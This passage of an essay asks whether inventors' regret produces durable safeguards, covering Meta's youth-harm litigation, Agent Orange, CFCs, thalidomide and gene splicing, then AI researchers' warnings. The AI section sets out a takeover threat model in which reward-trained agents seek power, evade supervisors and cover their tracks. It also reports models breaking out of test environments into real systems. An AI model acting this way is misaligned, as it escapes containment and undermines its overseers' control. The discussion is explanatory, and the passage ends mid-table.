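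Raskin may have helped jurors understand why willpower is often not enough, but he probably did not decide the case, because the jury had to decide whether Meta misled young people about risks it knew of, and he had no inside knowledge of that. Newsday (2026) reports that prosecutors were presenting the recorded testimony of Zuckerberg and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, as the centrepieces of their case.

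The judge then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. He found that it had, drawing heavily on internal documents and expert witnesses, in the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court. Witnesses described a 2018 report in which Meta's staff classed autoplay and endless scroll as "addictive-like". In a 2022 presentation, staff estimated that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. The judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for prevention and treatment, and to keep protections for teenagers in place for five years.

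Raskin may have helped to win the case, but the judge declined to order changes to autoplay or to infinite scroll, which Raskin had invented. He accepted Meta's comparison of its platforms to a factory, which a court may order to stop polluting but not to close. He left the matter to lawmakers because removing features that every rival kept could damage Meta unreasonably and might conflict with Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech.

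The largest result was Meta's settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. A federal trial of four states' claims had begun in Oakland, California, on 18 August, with Béjar as an early witness, and Meta settled eight days later. The judge quickly approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

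The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18. They get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. Meta must also block notifications at night and during school hours, offer a non-personalised feed, and stop showing teenagers how many likes a post has. The last term addresses Rosenstein's regret, 17 years after he helped create the like button. However, Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, say only that Meta must hide the counts by default. They also report criticism that the deal does nothing about infinite scroll.

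James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, attributed the settlement to damaging evidence at the trial and a bill pending in California. Béjar supplied some of that evidence, but he had led safety teams and testified about what Meta knew, so his role was closer to Haugen's than to Raskin's.

### How much does social media harm teenagers?

Researchers still disagree, and much of their disagreement is about what to measure. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. Regularly eating potatoes had an almost equally negative association with wellbeing. The psychologist Jean Twenge, Haidt and their colleagues replied that this average combined boys with girls and social media with television. When they looked only at girls'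 social media use, they found correlations between 0.11 and 0.24, which would explain roughly 1% to 6% of the variation.

In a study of about 11,000 British 14-year-olds, Yvonne Kelly and her colleagues found that girls who used social media for five hours a day or more scored 50% higher for symptoms of depression than girls who used it for one to three hours. Among boys the gap was 35%. But unhappy teenagers may also use social media more, so surveys like these can't show how much of the gap it caused.

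When Allcott and his colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Christopher Ferguson combined 27 social media experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of almost the same size, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt objects that some of those experiments lasted only days, and people may feel worse at first because they miss their phones. Experiments on individuals also can't measure what would happen if a teenager's friends all left social media at once.

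The New Mexico court heard much larger estimates. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, calculated that 26% of the young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. He adjusted for other causes recorded in a state survey and drew on published studies. Meta's experts answered that research had not established that social media causes mental illness, but the judge found their approach too restrictive.

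Ward's figure is probably too high, because a survey cannot record every other difference between heavy and light users. But a small average effect isn't trivial. If 30% of teenagers have symptoms of depression, an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would reduce that to about 27%, preventing around one case in ten. Results from adults may not apply to teenagers, but the calculation shows how both sides can describe similar evidence so differently. Some harms are outside this dispute, such as lost sleep and sexual extortion by strangers whom an algorithm has introduced. The evidence justifies night-time limits and safer defaults, but it is weaker for a complete ban, which would also deprive some teenagers of contact and support they value.

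### Will the limits last?

The companies' own tools fail the tests of a durable safeguard because no outsider can enforce them. The legal measures do better:

| Measure | Who enforces it | Has it outlived a change of government? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK children's design code | The data protection regulator | Yes, in 2024 | Online services likely to attract children |
| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom | Yes, in 2024 | Platforms with British users |
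| EU Digital Services Act | European Commission | A new Commission took office in 2024, under the same president | The largest platforms, for the rules on addictive design |
| Australia's age limit | The online safety regulator, through the courts | Not yet tested | Major social media platforms |
| New Mexico judgment | A state court | Too new, and its protections last five years | Meta, in one state |
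| Multistate settlement | A federal court, with an independent auditor | Too new, and it expires | Meta |

The two British measures pass all four tests, and the European law arguably does too. The American results are enforceable and bind executives who admit no fault, but they are temporary. Most of the settlement's terms last ten years, while the daily limit and night-time block initially last five, according to CyberInsider. EPIC, an American privacy group, says many of the terms repeat existing state laws or features Meta already claimed to offer.

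Both American results also leave out Meta's rivals, so teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can move to TikTok. To try to deal with this, the settlement lowers Meta's daily limit to one hour, lengthens the night-time block and increases what Meta owes the states if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. About $5 billion of the total depends on whether they do.

A law could bind every platform, but American courts might strike it down. California passed a version of the British design code in 2022, and a federal judge blocked it the next year on free speech grounds. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports similar doubts about whether the settlement's terms would survive if a legislature or a court imposed them. The states avoided that problem because Meta agreed to the terms, but its rivals are free to refuse them.

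## Would the safeguards have come without the regret?

Some safeguards would have come anyway. The treaty that protects the ozone layer and the American law that makes companies prove their drugs work both came without any known regret from the products' makers. In other cases, such as gene splicing, the makers' concern clearly shaped the rules. To tell the two kinds of case apart, we have to follow each campaign step by step and ask what else could have produced the same result.

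### From a private doubt to a rule

A regret has to pass through roughly five steps to become a rule:

1. Someone states it in public.
2. An organisation takes it up and keeps working after the first headlines.
3. Somebody writes a definite proposal.
4. An official with the power to adopt the proposal does so.
5. Someone enforces the result.

The order of the steps varies, but a campaign that misses one usually stops there. In his anguished letter of 2012, Kalashnikov proposed no limit on rifles. According to dynomight, Santos-Dumont appealed to the League of Nations after the First World War to ban aircraft as weapons, and offered 10,000 francs for the best written argument for a ban. The League never imposed one.

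Political scientists have two well-known theories of how these steps work. In the first, from *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992), officials who face a new technical problem may be unsure what their own interests are, so they turn to experts. The experts have most influence when they form an epistemic community, a group that shares values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. Members then gain places on advisory committees and in regulatory agencies, which keeps their ideas in use after the first alarm has passed.

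Haas expected such groups to matter most when officials are regulating something for the first time and have no firm views. This describes NIH in 1974 well, but not Truman in 1950, when the military chiefs already wanted a hydrogen bomb.

The second theory is about persuading people that something is wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour and describe its spread in three stages. Campaigners first persuade some governments, usually through an organisation. Once about a third of countries have accepted the norm, including any whose cooperation is essential, others tend to copy them to look respectable. Eventually people take the norm for granted. The first 20 countries to give women the vote did so after more than 80 years of campaigning, and another 48 followed in the next 20 years. Many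 norms never win enough support to reach the second stage.

Neither theory requires regret. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute campaigners' persistence to empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea. One of their main examples is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who had never made a weapon. He helped found the Red Cross after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. In Haas's theory, a remorseful inventor is useful mainly for expertise, which a colleague without regrets also has. Regret might still make an expert more believable or motivate years of unpaid campaigning.

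### Arthur Galston and Agent Orange

Arthur Galston, an American botanist, is a good example of someone motivated by regret. As a graduate student in the early 1940s, he found that a chemical could make soybeans flower sooner, but that too much of it made their leaves drop off. Military researchers later drew on this work in their search for defoliants. From 1962, American aircraft sprayed herbicides over South Vietnam to expose enemy forces and destroy crops. The most heavily used was Agent Orange, a mixture of two weedkillers, neither of which was the chemical he had studied. Galston's research was at most one contribution to its development, though writers often call him its inventor.

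In 1966 Galston and other plant scientists wrote to President Johnson to warn about the spraying, with little effect. Their case became much stronger in 1969, when the public learned that a government-funded study had found that one ingredient of Agent Orange caused birth defects in laboratory animals. Galston, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and others pressed the Nixon administration to act. The Pentagon suspended the use of Agent Orange in April 1970, and the last herbicide flights were in January 1971. In 1975 President Ford renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation on and around American bases.

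The animal study probably did more than Galston's remorse to stop the spraying. It also led officials to restrict the same ingredient at home, and by then the war was unpopular and American troops were leaving. But Galston had started campaigning three years before the results came out, so when they did, scientists were already asking for a specific change. Ford's order is written down, requires the president's approval for any exception, outlasted Ford by decades, and binds officers who have never heard of Galston. It therefore passes the four tests of a durable safeguard, but only barely, because any president could revoke it.

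Galston regretted his work in hindsight, since he was studying soybeans and had no reason to expect that his research would be used to destroy forests in a war. He had once thought that scientists could avoid doing harm by choosing harmless projects. He later decided that a scientist's only recourse was to "remain involved" with the work "to the end".

### The ozone treaty

The most successful safeguard, the one against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), did not come from their inventor's regret. Thomas Midgley, an American engineer, developed the first CFC in the late 1920s as a refrigerant to replace gases that could burn, explode or poison people. He demonstrated its safety by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle. Flavell-While's *Thomas Midgley* notes that he died in 1944 without learning of the damage CFCs would do.

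In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland challenged the belief that CFCs were harmless, according to Environment & Society Portal's *Hypothesis that CFCs damage ozone layer*. CFCs are so stable that they drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Molina and Rowland were outside critics who had not invented or sold CFCs, so they had nothing of their own to regret.

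The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but DuPont, the largest producer, refused to admit there was a problem, as NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* recounts. In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont broke with the rest of the industry and supported international limits. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

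Scholars disagree about who was responsible. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives much of the credit to an epistemic community that influenced both the American government and DuPont. A chart based on his work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Molina and Rowland as well as State Department officials, so some of the experts' allies already held power. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives more weight to the companies, because the treaty could work only if they found substitutes. Many observers suspected that DuPont backed regulation to create a market it expected to dominate.

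The science is the better explanation for the treaty itself. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, by Falkner's account, but it kept opposing limits. It revived that research only in 1986, after the evidence had grown stronger and regulation had become more likely. If the hope of selling substitutes had been enough, the company could have asked for rules ten years earlier. Falkner's explanation is more convincing for what happened after 1987. The original treaty would only have halved CFC use, and governments could later agree to eliminate CFCs because companies were racing to sell replacements.

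The Protocol easily passes the four tests. Every country has joined, members restrict trade in the chemicals with any non-member, and a fund helps poorer countries comply. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund's next three years, almost half of it carried over from earlier budgets. They could not agree on new measures against illegal trade or arrangements for new monitoring stations.

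The ozone layer is recovering over the long term, although the Antarctic ozone hole varies with the weather, so a single year is weak evidence. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades, with a peak loss more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and emissions of chemicals used to make other products could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

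Midgley did not regret his other famous invention, leaded petrol, and it had no effective safeguard for about half a century. Scientists warned him that the lead additive was "a creeping and malicious poison". Fifteen workers who made it died between 1923 and 1925. Midgley responded by rubbing the additive over his hands and inhaling its fumes in front of reporters. Public concern faded after an inconclusive government inquiry, and by 1963 the additive was in 98% of American petrol. Flavell-While credits the catalytic converter, which lead ruins, with the additive's eventual removal in most countries.

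Midgley's confidence may have mattered more than his regret would have. His demonstration reassured the public when they were most worried. If he had admitted in 1925 that the critics were right, he would have made the additive harder to defend, though the companies that profited from it could have found another spokesman.

### Thalidomide

In 1957 the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors in many countries later gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe birth defects, especially of the arms and legs, in more than 10,000 children, many of whom died soon after birth. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, linked the injuries to the drug, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961.

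The United States mostly escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected, so she kept returning the application as incomplete. She worried about reports of nerve damage in adults and did not yet know about the birth defects. The American distributor had still given doctors more than two million tablets for supposed trials.

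Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and his reform bill was in trouble. In July 1962 *The Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story. Congress passed the bill unanimously that autumn, without its main provisions on prices. Companies now had to prove in controlled studies that a drug worked, and could no longer sell it just because the agency had not objected.

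Regret among thalidomide's makers played no part in the American law. Grünenthal had defended the drug against early reports of harm and did not apologise until 2012. The disaster does not fully explain the law either. West Germany had far more victims but did not pass a comparable law until 1976. The American law required proof that drugs work, which would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because it worked well as a sedative. The disaster made legislators want to act quickly, and Congress adopted that requirement because it was already in Kefauver's bill.

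The 1938 law had a similar history. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The manufacturer's owner said he deeply regretted the deaths but denied responsibility. Congress, which had been debating drug reform for years, soon passed the law.

### Comparing the cases

The table counts concern before any harm as well as regret, because the makers' warnings could affect policy either way.

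| | Durable safeguard | No durable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **Makers voiced regret or concern** | Gene splicing (NIH guidelines); control of atomic energy (1946 Act); theft of nuclear material (Taylor); herbicides in war (Galston) | Military aircraft (Santos-Dumont); the Kalashnikov rifle; the hydrogen bomb (Oppenheimer's committee); infinite scroll in the United States (Raskin) |
| **Makers voiced neither** | CFCs; thalidomide | Leaded petrol until the 1970s; the Gatling gun; gain-of-function research on influenza |

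In the table, safeguards followed in four of the eight cases with regret or concern and in two of the five without, so a maker's regret is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safeguard. With so few cases, the difference between these rates is too small to show whether regret makes a safeguard more likely.

The selection of cases is an even bigger problem. Historians remember inventors who made dramatic confessions and disasters that changed the law. Hardly anyone writes about harmful products that nobody restricted and whose makers felt no regret. If 30 forgotten products of that kind belong in the bottom right cell, the rate of safeguards without regret falls from two in five to two in 35, and regret looks very effective. Academic research has a similar bias. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) complains that most studies of expert influence focus narrowly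 on groups of scientists and on single cases.

The top left cell also looks weaker under a strict definition of regret. Berg's group worried about future harm, and many of the scientists who lobbied for the 1946 Act had supported the bombing of Japan. This leaves only Taylor and Galston, and other events helped them both.

A disaster can also cause both the regret and the rule. If a product kills people, its designer may regret it and legislators may ban it, even if they never hear from the designer. Rivalry between countries can hide the effect of a campaign, as when the Cuban missile crisis came just before the test ban. The social media laws had several causes, including bereaved parents and leaked documents. Examining a single case closely is therefore more useful than counting cases.

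### Testing the recombinant DNA rules

Haas recommended a slow but sensible method for such tests. Researchers identify the experts and their beliefs, trace their contacts with officials, work out which other outcomes were possible, and consider rival explanations. They also compare places where the experts were active with places where they were not. The 1976 NIH guidelines are a good case for this method because the scientists left so many documents.

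The scientists' concern came before the guidelines, so it could have produced them. Their letters of 1973 and 1974 came before most of the bills in Congress, and there had been no accident that could have prompted officials to act on their own.

The rules should also contain ideas traceable to the scientists' proposals. NIH set up the advisory committee that the 1974 letter had requested, and its guidelines kept Asilomar's four grades of precaution. These similarities are only moderately strong evidence, since any cautious official might have graded the risks. The requirement to use weakened bacteria is much better evidence, because it was a new idea from the scientists' own discussions, and an official working from older laboratory safety rules would have been unlikely to invent it.

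If the warning led to the rules, some people should also have worked on both. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at NIH, co-chaired the 1973 conference where scientists first voted on the concern, signed the resulting letter, helped organise Asilomar and then worked on the guidelines. Haas expected experts to gain lasting influence in this way.

By 1976, dangerous natural microbes had infected many laboratory workers, whereas spliced DNA had hurt nobody. Yet the compulsory rules NIH issued that year covered only recombinant DNA. Laboratories that grew natural pathogens worked mostly under advisory guidance until Congress began regulating a list of them in the 1990s. NIH funded both kinds of research at many of the same institutions, but no group like Berg's had demanded binding rules for natural pathogens. The comparison is imperfect because gene splicing was also new and frightening, but the known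 danger doesn't easily explain the difference in rules.

The main rival explanation, which Sundaram raises as a possibility for Asilomar, is that the scientists wanted to prevent stricter rules from outside. That motive doesn't explain the original warning well, and even if true, it would change our view of their motives more than of their influence.

So the scientists' concern very probably caused these particular rules. Without it, some rules would probably have come, because gene splicing was spreading quickly and other people would have noticed the risks. They might have come years later, after an accident or a scare, and Congress might have written them into law, which would have made them harder to relax when the experiments turned out to be safe.

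### Where campaigns failed

Campaigns failed most often at the fourth step, getting someone in power to adopt the proposal. Szilard's petition, the advice against the hydrogen bomb, Santos-Dumont's appeal, the proposed moratorium on gene-edited children and the Center for Humane Technology's licensing plan all failed there. This count leaves out regrets that nobody voiced, which failed at the first step.

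Enforcement was the next most common weakness. Many of the rules officials did adopt had gaps, as the NIH guidelines do for private companies, or were easy to leave, as the ABM Treaty was.

Proposals did better when an official already had a reason to want one. Senator McMahon was looking for an issue when the atomic scientists arrived in Washington, and Kefauver needed a way to save his bill. NIH was paying for gene-splicing research and had no rules for it. The physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had at least as much expertise and moral seriousness as Berg's group, but they asked Truman to give up a weapon he expected the Soviet Union to build.

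## What do AI researchers regret, and what have they asked for?

The AI researchers who have publicly changed their minds mostly regret noticing the dangers late, and hardly any say they were wrong to do the work. Their requests have become more ambitious. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton wanted companies to stop enlarging their models until they knew whether they could control them. By July 2026 more than a thousand people at those companies were asking the US government to help create a way to slow the whole industry. Their critics reply that the danger is imaginary, or that the warnings are good for business.

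### Wiener and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent part of the Second World War working out how to aim guns by predicting an aircraft's path. After the war, a researcher working on guided missiles asked him for a copy of a wartime report. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that he would publish nothing more that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He admitted that his refusal was only a formal protest, because the researcher could get the report elsewhere.

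In *Cybernetics* (1948), his book on control and communication in machines and animals, Wiener was gloomier. He thought scientists could not suppress the new techniques, and that trying would leave the work to the least responsible engineers. In 1960 he warned that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. AI safety researchers still quote that warning.

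Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists wanted to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not take over work that requires respect, understanding and love, even if they become able to do it. He also opposed research on speech recognition, partly because governments could use it to monitor telephone calls. His protest is not known to have led to a rule.

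### Hinton, from 2023 to 2026

Hinton left Google because his forecast had changed. He had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but by March 2023 he thought it might take 20 or less. Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, reports that Hinton feared fake content, lost jobs and "bad actors". He praised Google's conduct. He had not signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But his own request that companies stop scaling up was stricter in one way, because it had no end date.

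His requests then widened. In October 2023 he asked governments to commit not to build battlefield robots, according to Fortune (2023). In October 2025 he signed a public call to ban the development of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it.

He also became more critical of AI companies. In his view, the obvious way to profit from AI, apart from charging for chatbots, is to replace workers with something cheaper (Ma, 2025). In March 2026 he said that where AI will end up is not the main concern of researchers and companies (Fortune, 2026).

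In November 2026 Hinton said humanity might have been better off never developing AI. According to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*, he also thought governments might not regulate AI properly until after a major catastrophe, but that there was still time. This goes further than anything he said in 2023, when he was worried about misuse and the next step in scaling. It is still hindsight regret, because he was judging how AI has turned out, not whether he should have known better in the 1980s.

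### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. He signed the March 2023 letter. That May he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would progress.

Bengio read the arguments about losing control of AI years before he took them seriously. He suspects this was because he and his colleagues wanted to feel good about their work. This brings him closer to guilty regret than Hinton, since he admits ignoring a warning. But he also thought the danger was many decades away, as did most of his field.

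In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system might check the actions of other AI systems. In September 2026 he told AFP (2026), "We're losing control".

### Paul Christiano and training from human feedback

Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, where he worked from 2017 to the start of 2021. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The first model then learns by trial and error to give answers that the second scores highly. RLHF helped turn models that only continued text into assistants such as ChatGPT.

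Some people who worry about AI think Christiano made it more dangerous by making it more useful. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), he still stood by his reasons for the work, arguing that researchers needed to get a basic method working before they could study how it fails. He had expected some failures, because people can't always tell whether an answer is good, and a model might behave well only until it had a chance not to. He guessed "wildly" that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

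A critic replied under the post that ChatGPT alone might have brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. He put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, though nobody can check his estimate or the critic's.

Christiano does not appear to have withdrawn this defence, but he has become much more alarmed about AI. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. He set out his fears in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026):

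1. AI may soon be able to do all of AI research. He thought this could take anywhere from several months to several years.
2. Better AI would then speed up the research that produces better AI. If this feedback outruns diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months could bring more progress in methods than the past decade.
3. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. This could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks.
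4. Without much better ways of making AI do what people intend, humans would permanently lose control of a superintelligent system, and most people could die.

The second step is the most uncertain, and Christiano says the evidence for it is weak. The third step is a more general form of the weakness he had seen in RLHF from the start, so his warning is more a continuation of his earlier views than a confession.

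He became more pessimistic during the autumn. On 9 November he opened the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto, by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he described the chance over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In September he had put the one-year risk at 4%.

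He also wants developers to stop improving their training methods until they can protect them from theft, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. That might take six to 12 months. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, a thief could use its methods to advance quickly. He was speaking for himself, not the board, and admitted that few people share this view.

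### "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have"

Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. The excuse holds only if someone else would have made the same advance, would have made it soon enough for the delay not to matter, and would have been no more careful with it.

The first claim is strong in Hinton's case. He helped to popularise backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, in 1986, but several researchers worked it out independently. A Swiss group was winning image-recognition contests with neural networks in 2011, a year before his students' most famous success. The second claim is weaker, because only a few groups kept working on neural networks for much of the 1990s and 2000s, and his was one of the most important. His estimate that AI would have come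 "a week or two" later without him therefore looks low, though any other figure would also be a guess.

A delay can matter even when the invention is inevitable. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI will arrive in January 2036, or in July 2035 if one gifted researcher joins the field. Other engineers will finish a reliable way to control it in May 2036, whatever she does. From the AI's arrival until then, there is a 1% chance of disaster each month. If she stays out of the field, the world spends four months at risk, and the total chance of disaster is about 4%. If she joins, it spends ten months at risk, and the chance more than doubles, to almost 10%.

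The result changes if the engineers can't start on the controls until they have the finished system to study. If they then need ten months, the world spends ten months at risk whether or not she hurries. Christiano's defence of RLHF relied partly on this idea, since he expected most useful safety work to happen once dangerous systems were close. Earlier AI would also bring benefits sooner, such as new medicines, and these could outweigh a small added risk.

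Which version is closer to the truth depends on the safeguard. Some technical research needs powerful models. But laws, treaties and secure buildings take time however capable the models are, and Christiano himself asked in November for time to improve security. So the excuse is weaker now than it was when Hinton was struggling to make neural networks work.

The excuse also fails for a group, because nobody would replace a thousand researchers at once, even if each may be right that a colleague would replace them. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the chief technology officer of the driverless-car company Mobileye, told Shaked that "if someone doesn't invent something, someone else will", and that any one country restricting AI faces the same problem. He concluded that only a worldwide coalition could work, and that forming one would be very hard.

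Some researchers make a bolder claim, that somebody worse would have done the work if they hadn't. Wiener feared this in 1948. Many Manhattan Project physicists had earlier feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, though it didn't. The argument works for an AI company only if the company is more careful than its rivals and doesn't make them hurry.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint appeal about automated AI research. It says that AI could make the world dramatically better, but that this is not guaranteed. Leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and there is "a real risk" that AI's abilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control them. The appeal says governments, industry and society may therefore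 need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once.

The statement's one request is for the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The site lists 1,386 signatories. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that an online user saved on 28 July, contains the first 1,134:

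| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Google and Meta employ far more people than Anthropic, so their signatories are a much smaller share of their staff. Almost a quarter of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. They propose no pause, deadline, danger threshold or law, and they don't specify what the tools would be. These might include a way to check how much computing power a rival country is using to train AI. The signatories promise nothing themselves and express no regret for their work.

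The request was vague, which made it easier for a thousand people to sign, but some of them wanted more than it asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the point at which AI can build ever better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing AI development would work only if done internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

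### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One of the signatories was Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI. In early September he resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026), he said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were caught in a race because they believed nobody else would be as responsible. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or demand different conditions.

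Coxon was voicing concern about the future, and the news reports mention no secret documents. His post was mainly evidence of what people inside the companies believe, and colleagues still at Anthropic confirmed much of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that senior employees are more worried than junior ones, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

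Hinton supported the warning too. In Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he calls a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate".

Coxon's message was not new, but many more people saw it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's, when he left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, when he left Anthropic in February 2026, had about one million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million views within days. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports this as 100 million people, but view counts include repeat views.

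Lichtenberg offers several explanations. One is that Coxon's colleagues backed him publicly, and another is that the public had turned against the industry. By September, polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, and many worried about their electricity bills. A third is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a false claim as easily as a true one, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right.

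The data-centre explanation is only partly convincing. Opinion turned in February and March, just as Sharma's post appeared, and people can be angry about electricity prices without fearing extinction. Events that summer probably mattered at least as much as data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, so readers in September had a recent example of what Coxon was describing.

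### Researchers who reject the danger

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known dissenter. In 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." He argues that language models do not really understand the physical world and cannot plan well, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate.

The argument that AI's abilities are weak has become harder to defend. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, told Shaked in about 2023 that AI "isn't as strong as people think". By November 2026, Christiano could point to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

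LeCun's point about motives is better, but it does not fully answer Christiano's argument, which never assumes that AI would want power for its own sake. An agent that learns to get high scores may learn to evade its supervisors because evasion raises the score. The summer's break-ins are some evidence of this, since nobody had asked the models to attack real companies. But the models were taking hacking tests at the time, so the incidents are clearer evidence of poor containment and excessive persistence than of any ambition to take over.

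The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that businesses and governments adopt new technology slowly, and that a system that performs very well in a laboratory does not automatically gain power in the world. This is a strong argument against forecasts that AI will transform the whole economy in a year or two. It is a weaker argument against warnings about hacking, because an AI system can break into a computer without businesses or governments adopting it first.

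The dissenters are right that the probabilities are soft, and people often compare estimates of different things:

| Source of the estimate | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed in 2022 | Extinction or a similarly severe outcome | None given | 5% (typical answer) |
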